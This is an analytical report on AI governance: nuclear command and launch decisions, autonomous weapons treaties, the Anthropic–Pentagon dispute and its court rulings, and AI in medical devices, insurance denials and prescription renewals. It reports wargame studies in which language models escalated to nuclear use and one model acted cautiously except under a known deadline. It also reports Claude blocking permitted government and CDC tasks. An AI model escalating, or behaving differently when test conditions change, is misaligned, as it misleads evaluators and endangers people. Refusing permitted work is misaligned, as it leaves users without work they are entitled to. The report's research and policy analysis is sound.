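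The number of people involved may be harder to conceal. If each attack needs ten minutes of an operator's attention, sixty operators can direct at most 360 attacks an hour. If their army carries out 900 in an hour, people cannot have directed most of them. A foreign intelligence service could make a rough estimate this way, but it would seldom know the number of operators well enough to convince anyone else.

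Outsiders can easily see that a drone struck a town, but they can hardly ever tell whether a person approved the attack. A treaty might therefore achieve more with limits on location, type of target and flight time than with a general requirement of human control. Such limits are cruder, since they would forbid some careful attacks and permit some careless ones. They would also let an army use machines to choose among military targets in unpopulated areas, which many campaigners would find hard to accept.

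### A treaty without the objectors

Supporters of a treaty can negotiate outside the CCW, and Løvold argues that they now have to. They could ask the General Assembly, which decides by vote, to start negotiations, or hold their own conference, as the states behind the landmine treaty did. They could start from the experts' text and add the two prohibitions it lacks, so the years of talks would not be wasted.

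One objection to a treaty is that the states with the most advanced weapons would stay out. Japan argued in 2024 that rules on these weapons can work in a dangerous region only if all the relevant states agree to them, including those with advanced technology. 日本時事新聞 says that a treaty without China, Russia and North Korea would restrict Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons untouched. A country in that position has a serious reason to hesitate to join, particularly if nobody can verify what the others are doing.

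The objection is weaker as a defence of the CCW, because a protocol adopted there would bind only the states that joined it. The United States and Russia could let the others negotiate and then decline to sign. Consensus also lets them prevent willing states from making rules for themselves in that forum. A separate treaty removes that power but also excludes the opponents from the drafting, where they might have accepted a weaker rule.

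A treaty among willing states could still affect states outside it if its members stopped supplying them. Members could forbid their companies to sell complete autonomous weapons to those states, which might work reasonably well. Stopping sales of cameras and cheap computers like those in the Zaporizhzhia drones would be much harder, since the same parts go into farm machinery and toys. The treaty would probably affect its own members most, by giving them an agreed standard for buying weapons and judging each other's conduct.

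### Who decides on a nuclear launch?

Nuclear weapons are in one respect easier to agree on, because every government can see that an accidental launch might destroy its own country. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two countries had said so together. Their affirmation is a political statement with no definitions, inspections or penalties.

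The United States, Britain and France had gone further in a joint paper for a 2022 nuclear conference, promising to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and analysis that reach a leader, but a technician watching an AI system's display might count as human involvement. Russia did not join either statement.

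In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution urging nuclear-armed states to keep any AI in their nuclear command systems under human control. More than a hundred states voted for it, but the United States and Russia voted against. Their votes show that they will not let other states set this rule for them. They do not mean that either country wants a machine to start a nuclear war, since the United States made a largely similar promise in 2022. Three months before the resolution, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Security Council that any decision on nuclear use must rest with humans.

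American law has moved in the same direction. The defence act for fiscal 2025 states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of June 2026 would go further and ban autonomy and AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", the Arms Control Association reports. Members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023. The committee did not adopt a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. The ban will bind the Pentagon only if the joint House-Senate text includes it and becomes law.

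Even then, outsiders would have trouble checking compliance, because nuclear command systems are highly secret. Congress can ask questions in closed session and withhold money, but China and the United States would have to take each other's promises on trust.

### What comes before the decision

A president deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons depends on other people and machines for almost everything he knows. Satellites detect the heat of rockets, and radars follow objects in flight. Computers compare these signals with known patterns, and officers judge whether an attack is under way. Planners have already prepared options, each with a list of targets. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a nearby submarine takes much less, so the president may have only minutes to decide. If an AI system wrongly reports an attack and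 recommends a reply, and the president agrees, the launch would not break a promise that a human will make the launch decision.

A rare event makes even good warnings unreliable. Let p be the probability that an attack really begins on a given night, d the probability that the system detects it, and f the probability of a false alarm on a night without one. The probability that an alarm is real is then

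dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Suppose p is one in a million, d is 99 per cent and f is one in 10,000. Then about 1 per cent of alarms are real. If engineers make false alarms a hundred times rarer, that share rises only to about 50 per cent, and the officers will have seen so few false alarms that they may trust the next alarm completely.

In a crisis, p is higher. If the chance of an attack has risen to one in a thousand, the original system's alarm is real about 91 per cent of the time. The officers would be right to take it far more seriously, although the equipment is the same and acting on one of the 9 per cent of alarms that are false could start a nuclear war. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true value of p. The officers have to estimate it from the political situation, which satellites can't detect.

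### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre of the Soviet satellite warning system, south of Moscow. Relations with the United States were very bad. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. The computer reported an American missile launch and rated the report's reliability as high. It then reported four more launches.

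Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and he knew the system was new and had been rushed into service. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches, though it could not have detected missiles so early in their flight. He later said he had put the odds of a false alarm at about even. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

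Petrov could not have launched anything himself. His superiors might have waited for the radars even if he had reported an attack, so saying that he alone prevented a war is an exaggeration. But he stopped the initial error before it reached people with less time and less knowledge of the equipment. He could do so because he had information from outside the system, namely his understanding of how it worked and what an attack was likely to look like.

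The Soviet system was not AI in the modern sense, and an engineer could have programmed it to distrust an attack by five missiles. A modern model trained on many kinds of reflection might have recognised the sunlight. This is a good reason to use AI to look for mistakes in warnings, particularly if it gives a leader more time. But if the same model combines the satellite and radar data before anyone sees them, officers can no longer check one against the other. An officer in Petrov's position would see a single high-confidence conclusion and would not know that the two instruments disagreed.

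AI can also increase the pressure to launch early even when it has no role in the launch decision. Several countries protect some of their missiles by moving them around on lorries. If a rival's software becomes good at finding those lorries, a country may fear losing its missiles in a surprise attack and plan to fire them at the first warning. A ban that covers only the launch decision doesn't address this problem, which is a reason to take Gillibrand's proposal on targeting seriously. However, verifying compliance would be nearly impossible, because software that finds missile lorries can also find ordinary ones.

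### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers have used wargames to study how language models would behave as advisers or decision-makers in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, a 2024 paper by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, describes tests in which a model played all eight countries in an invented world. In each of 14 turns, the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three situations: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict. They built up arms even from the neutral start, and nuclear attacks occurred, though rarely. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm.

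That experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have been calmer. *Human vs. Machine*, also from 2024, compared the two. Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, then had language models simulate such teams. People and models agreed on many of the broad choices, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. The simulated players' personalities made little difference to the models' choices, even when the instructions described all the players as strict pacifists. Real advisers disagree partly because they are different people, and a simulated committee may lack the safeguard of such disagreement.

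Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. They could choose from many actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. No model surrendered or fully gave way. All-out nuclear attacks were rare.

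The 95 per cent is 20 games out of 21. If the games were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76 to nearly 100 per cent. But they were not a random sample of real crises. Payne wrote the scenarios and the ladder, and a model may have treated the task as a game to win, in which nobody died if it chose badly. A group of students might also use nuclear weapons freely under such rules. The experiment is weak evidence of how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real president, and newer models have since overtaken all three that were tested.

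GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and often lost them. When the game had a known final turn, it escalated sharply and won most of the time. An official who had tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it cautious. Officials responding to a nuclear warning have only minutes to decide, so any test of an AI adviser has to include a deadline.

No nuclear power has announced a plan to let a language model launch missiles, and the experiments do not suggest that one is about to. The experiments matter because a limit that covers only the launch decision would still let a model draft the options, rank them and summarise the intelligence. Governments could narrow that gap by forbidding AI to recommend nuclear use, by keeping satellite and radar reports separate until a person has seen both, and by never counting an AI system's conclusion as confirmation of the data it came from.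 Each could adopt these rules without a treaty or inspections of other countries, because a false alarm endangers the country that acts on it. However, the Soviet Union built a system known as Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed its leaders, and a government that expects to lose its leaders in the first minutes of an attack may again decide that a machine is the safer choice.

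## Can an AI company limit what a military does with its product?

Armies buy much of their AI from private companies, which can set limits on its use in the sales contract. In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon labelled the company a risk to national security, and two courts have since reached opposite results on whether it could do so.

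### "Any lawful use"

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute and relies mostly on uncontested facts. From March 2025 the military used special versions called Claude Gov. Its terms of use came to allow offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat those terms as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

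That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, extended the demand to every supplier. He told officials in a memorandum on AI strategy to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts this provision cannot add limits beyond those set by law.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude could not yet reliably carry out such warfare, and that nobody had written surveillance law with AI in mind. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in the operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that this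 raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that his company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If he refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.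 A day later Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft of a contract.

### Two statutes, two rulings

Hegseth had invoked two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California on 27 August. On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the company by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

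| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What makes them one | They may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | They may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
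| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Lin found that the government had retreated from its main argument, that Anthropic could reach Claude through a back door after delivery. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, and Michael's four-page memorandum based much of that distrust on the company's statements to the press. Lin ruled this unlawful retaliation, but added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. A week later Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reports. The designation under the 2018 law was still in force.

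The appeals court deferred more to the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once blocked tasks for government users. He added that the argument over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. He held that a company can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic had objected that it has no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using models "trapped in amber".

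The different wording of the two laws explains most of the conflict, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from much the same events. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and lost nothing by it until it rejected the contract term (his reasoning is reproduced at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Lin had already written that the restrictions, too, had been in place for two years without complaint, and that Hegseth threatened the designation only after the dispute had reached the newspapers. The timing cannot settle this, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism. Katsas's account explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. Lin's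 better explains why Hegseth also tried to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on work unrelated to the military, which he did not need to do to get a different contract.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, read the 2018 law as covering deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon dislikes would certainly count as a manipulator. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, takes up her warning in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Despite CCIA's support for Anthropic, the worry follows from the majority's own definition.

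On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse expects the full court to take it, because that court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). In the meantime, lawyers advise contractors to assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*).

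### What a supplier can see and stop

A supplier can try to limit a customer through the contract or the model's training, by running the model on its own computers, or by ending the service. All four work less well on a classified network than on the open market.

Anthropic's two exceptions were only contract terms. The company had no technical means of enforcing them, and it could not detect a breach by itself because it could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. The terms were therefore not a limit Anthropic could enforce, although it could sue or decline to renew the contract if it heard of a breach from a contractor or a journalist. The exception for weapons was also narrow, since it did not forbid using Claude to help plan attacks, as the military reportedly did in Iran, as long as people approved the targets.

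A limit trained into a model works on any network, including those its maker cannot monitor. But a customer can get a limit relaxed by asking. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic and its partners then arranged access suited to the CDC's work. The Pentagon also tests every new version before approving it, and can keep the old one or buy a rival's model if the new one refuses too much. Training is also a poor way to prevent autonomous attacks, because a model that has to identify a tank in a photograph usually cannot detect whether its answer will go to an analyst or to a missile.

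A supplier has much more power over how its model is used if it hosts the model itself. On Anthropic's commercial service, separate safeguards check for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Once the model is installed on a military system, the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had offered to let the Pentagon call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic would then have learned of at least some sensitive uses, but an officer might have had to call the company in the middle of an operation.

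A supplier can withdraw its product only slowly, because installed versions keep working after it stops delivering new ones. In this case the customer also controlled the timing. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, but Hegseth instead required Anthropic to continue its service for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude. An abrupt end could have endangered troops who had come to depend on Claude, just as switching off a ventilator can endanger a patient.

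Anthropic won in California partly because it could neither read the military's prompts nor shut Claude down. If it had been able to do both, it could have enforced its limits, but the government's claim about a back door would have been largely true. A supplier therefore cannot easily offer both a limit it can enforce and a product the military can rely on. One way round this is to have a government inspector with a security clearance check for breaches. The inspector could read the risk scores that Anthropic cannot, but would have no means of switching off a system in battle.

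### Who should set the limit?

Anthropic's first argument was that a maker knows where its system fails. Amodei wrote to Michael on 15 January that the proposed limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing military expertise. A maker learns of failures from thousands of customers, and often notices a pattern before any one of them does. But the Pentagon runs its own tests, on tasks that the company never sees. The argument strongly supports requiring a supplier to disclose what it knows, but gives weaker support for letting it forbid a use after the customer has read the warning. It also stops applying once a later model is reliable enough.

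The argument that the law lags behind the technology is harder to answer. An "any lawful use" clause protects people only as far as the law does. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite, so a supplier that signs the clause accepts future changes it has not seen. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". A contract could meet part of this concern by specifying the rules in force on the day it is signed. Officials would still choose the rules, but they could not loosen them for that product without renegotiating with the supplier.

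The government countered that elected leaders should decide how the country fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and another company might use the same power to withhold its software from a war that most voters support. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The objection is convincing if limits have to be settled by telephone during an operation, but much less so if both sides know the terms in advance. The Pentagon had used Claude under such terms for two years.

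The democratic argument also fails to justify everything the government did. It entitles the Pentagon to buy elsewhere, which Anthropic never disputed. The company's lawyer told the appeals court that a government can choose not to buy a model that does not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Even Thayer, who supported the government in court, grants in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business". He objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical software keeps control over lawful military uses.

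That uncertainty is real even without a back door, because a company that objects to a use has a motive to train a refusal into the next version, and the Pentagon's tests could miss it. A signed contract can't rule this out. The government told Lin's court that Anthropic could alter a model in secret "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", but a company that had accepted every term could do the same. If the danger is a hidden refusal in the middle of a battle, better testing and a second supplier ready to take over would protect troops more than a contract term allowing "any lawful use".

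### When others will sell

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power". Three days later, within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff in a leaked memorandum that the "safety layer" in that deal was "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor that had just taken his customer, so his remark is weak evidence about the deal. The January memorandum is better evidence of what rivals have to accept, because it prescribes the words "any lawful use" for every contract. A rival may still add a filter to its model, but under that wording the Pentagon could presumably insist that the company remove any filter that blocked a lawful request.

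A single refusal is therefore unlikely to keep AI out of autonomous weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies could each do the job, and that each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance of refusing, it is about 3 per cent. Real refusals are not independent. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that one company's refusal can encourage people at others. Punishment discourages refusal. Anthropic expected the full set of measures to cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts about being associated with it. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between agreeing to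 the secretary's demands and risking the same label.

A company's refusal can still delay a military use, and a clearly better product gives the company some bargaining power. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting where he issued his ultimatum. In April, while the government was defending the ban in court, the White House was discussing Anthropic's new model, Mythos, with Amodei, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use it. But that advantage lasts only until a rival catches up. Congress could write both exceptions into law. The Pentagon would then be bound by them whichever company it bought from, and no supplier would lose a contract by insisting on them.

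## What limits apply when AI takes part in medical decisions?

Medicine already has much of the law that was missing from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because governments regulated doctors, devices and insurers long before AI. In the United States, the FDA regulates software that diagnoses patients or advises on treatment. Insurance regulators and Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, set the rules for refusing to pay for care. States decide who may practise medicine, which matters once software acts without a clinician. A single AI model could advise on treatment, refuse payment and act without a clinician, and face different limits in each role.

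### Software that advises doctors

In the United States, the FDA's public list of AI devices passed 1,200 in 2025, and more than nine in ten had come through a procedure called 510(k) clearance. The maker shows the FDA that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often with tests on stored scans and no trial on patients. A program that marks suspected bleeding on brain scans can therefore go on sale before anyone has shown that patients do better with it. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk goes through a fuller review, called De Novo classification. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which normally requires clinical trials.

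AI devices also change after clearance, and a significant change ordinarily needs a new application. Since December 2022, American law has let a maker get planned changes approved in advance. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes each change, how the company will test it, and the risks. If the brain-scan program works with two brands of scanner, for example, the plan might let the company retrain it for a third, provided the new version still finds 95 per cent of the bleeds in a fixed set of scans. To make the program look for tumours as well, the company would have to apply again. This is a sensible way to handle updates, because the regulator agrees the test before anybody knows the result. But the company runs the test itself, and the stored scans may not resemble those of next year's patients.

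Software that advises health professionals does not need FDA review if it meets four conditions that Congress set in 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the software must not analyse medical images or signals, which excludes the brain-scan program. It must work from medical information such as patient records, and it must support a professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for the advice, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

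In January 2026, the FDA interpreted these conditions more loosely in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software that gave a single recommendation used to count as a device. The agency now intends not to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA does not define this phrase. The National Law Review reports that use in time-critical decisions no longer disqualifies software under the third condition. The day after it released the new interpretation, the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*.

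There is a reasonable case for the first change. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts critics' arguments that the old guidance set conditions beyond the statute and held back useful products. Adding a second-best antibiotic to a program's output to keep it exempt did not make the program safer. But the exemption depends on a doctor checking the software's reasons, and experiments on human approval suggest that this check is unreliable. A doctor who sees one recommendation and has a minute to act has even less chance to check those reasons.

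Faults in AI devices often emerge soon after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in JAMA Health Forum in 2025, examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most commonly for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. This is consistent with patients encountering faults that a trial would have found, but does not prove it, because a recall can be as minor as a software patch and a dangerous device that nobody monitors may never be recalled.

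The European Union requires more before sale. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation authorised by a government to assess devices. Software belongs in the highest risk class if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. European law has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a doctor can review. The AI Act will add duties on data, records and human oversight, but these do not yet apply to medical devices. Britain is still designing its system. A review found the existing framework inadequate for healthcare AI, according to pharmaphorum's *UK review recommends 'L plates' for new healthcare AIs* (2026). The government then accepted all 44 of the review's recommendations, including continuous monitoring after deployment, according to pharmaphorum's *UK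 backs all health AI proposals in commission report* (2026).

### Refusing to pay for care

Many patients cannot get a treatment if their insurer refuses to pay for it. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the complaint in the UnitedHealth case, the company stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, and his family spent at least $12,000 a month on his care until he died the following year. A patient whose family cannot pay may go home before he can stand safely and die of complications from a fall, and his death certificate will not mention the refusal. Patients can also die when a refusal delays a cancer drug or a scan. In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, 29 per cent of doctors reported that insurers' advance approval requirements had led to a serious adverse event for a patient. Doctors resent these requirements and were answering from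 memory, so the figure does not measure how often refusals cause harm.

Lokken's estate and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth on 14 November 2023. UnitedHealth's tool, nH Predict, forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing her with earlier patients. The plaintiffs allege that the company let this forecast replace doctors' judgment in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover about half of people in Medicare. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

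In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law overrode several of the state-law claims against UnitedHealth. The claim that UnitedHealth broke the terms of its own plans survived (Midpage, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2025). Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, explain that those terms promised that clinicians would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs are therefore trying to enforce a limit that the insurer wrote itself, and another insurer could avoid the same claim by leaving the promise out.

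UnitedHealth opposed the plaintiffs' request for internal documents, but on 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered broad disclosure about its AI-driven claims processes, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. In the latest ruling, on 1 September, the court let the company amend its answer to the complaint, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), although the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. UnitedHealth wanted to add the "filed-rate" defence, which prevents customers from recovering money by challenging a price that a regulator has accepted. The plaintiffs argue that they overpaid for their insurance, a claim that *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) traces to the original complaint, so the defence could limit what patients recover even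 if the algorithm did make the decisions. Almost three years after the suit began, no court has ruled on whether the algorithm made them.

### What successful appeals prove

The plaintiffs' best-known figure is that more than 90 per cent of appealed refusals were overturned. In their complaint, they also say that about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. If both figures are right, patients appealed 20 of every 10,000 refusals and won about 18, and nobody checked the other 9,980.

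Let a be the share of refusals that patients appeal and s the share of those appeals that succeed. If every successful appeal means a wrong refusal and every failed one a correct refusal, the overall share of wrong refusals lies between

as and as + (1 − a)

KFF, a health policy research group, found that patients in Medicare Advantage appealed 11.7 per cent of refusals of advance approval in 2023, and that insurers reversed 81.7 per cent of the appealed refusals at least in part. These rates put the share of wrong refusals between 10 and 98 per cent. The lower figure assumes that every refusal without an appeal was right, and the upper one that every such refusal was wrong. Even the lower figure may be too high, since some appeals succeed only because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time.

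A random sample of refusals gives a much better estimate. In 2022 the federal health department's inspector general published a review of refusals that large Medicare Advantage insurers had made during one week in 2019. Of the sampled refusals of advance approval, 13 per cent were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. The review covered refusals of every kind, so its figure does not apply to nH Predict. But a regulator could order the same kind of review for any insurer's algorithm without waiting for patients to appeal. Many of these patients are old and ill, and some will die before an appeal succeeds.

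### Laws that require a clinician to refuse

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, is the model for state laws on insurers' algorithms. Insurers may use software to help process requests, but only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The software must use the patient's own history and circumstances, not only group data, and regulators can inspect it. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025.

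These laws require human approval where it does the most good, but a person can sign off without a careful review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, another insurer, had used a computer system to reject over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system handled claims for routine tests that patients had already had. Even so, a doctor working at that speed could comply with a rule that only doctors may reject claims. A minimum review time would be easy to evade, so it would be better for regulators to test the doctors with planted errors.

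SB 1120 would not have helped Lokken's family even if they had lived in California, because federal law overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves. Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and base each decision on the individual patient. The agency that runs Medicare clarified that insurers may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end care based on that prediction alone. A doctor or other suitable professional must review any refusal made on medical grounds.

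Medicare is also trying AI review, in a six-year pilot called WISeR that began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to check requests for selected services that Medicare suspects are overused, such as knee arthroscopy for arthritis. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request, and the pilot excludes emergency care, so a mistake is less likely to kill than a mistake about nursing home care. The payment scheme is harder to defend, because the companies earn a share of what Medicare saves, which gives the clinician's employer a reason to prefer refusals.

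### Prescriptions renewed without a doctor

Utah is testing an AI system that may eventually renew prescriptions with no doctor involved. Doctronic, the company that built it, needed the state to suspend its rules on practising medicine without a licence. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) covers 192 drugs, including contraceptives, antidepressants, blood-pressure pills and blood thinners, but excludes controlled substances. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new drug or change a dose.

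A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle, and the system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If her answers conflict, fall outside its guidelines or suggest a complication, it must pass the case to a doctor licensed in Utah. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist can send a renewal back to a doctor. The contract reduces the doctors' role in three phases.

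| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

These patient numbers are small for a decision that can kill. By the 3/n rule, if 250 patients were treated without a dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as one in 83. If all 1,250 were, it could still be as high as one in 417. The phases are also not fixed. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the trial was still in phase one after seven months, and that doctors will check only a tenth of cases in phase two, much less than promised in the contract.

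In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and sent the rest to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9 per cent, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. They considered 31 per cent of the referrals overly cautious. Fierce Healthcare reports that either a first or a second doctor found 97 per cent of the renewals appropriate. But the second doctor reviewed only cases that the first had not approved, so the extra review could only raise the agreement rate.

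Even at 97 per cent, the AI recommended a renewal that neither doctor found appropriate in about two of every hundred requests. In phase three, most such renewals would go straight to the pharmacy. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had collected, so they could easily miss a question it had failed to ask. The state has since started an independent review. Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would save doctors' time, but the phase one results would then describe an older version of the system.

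### The missing medical record

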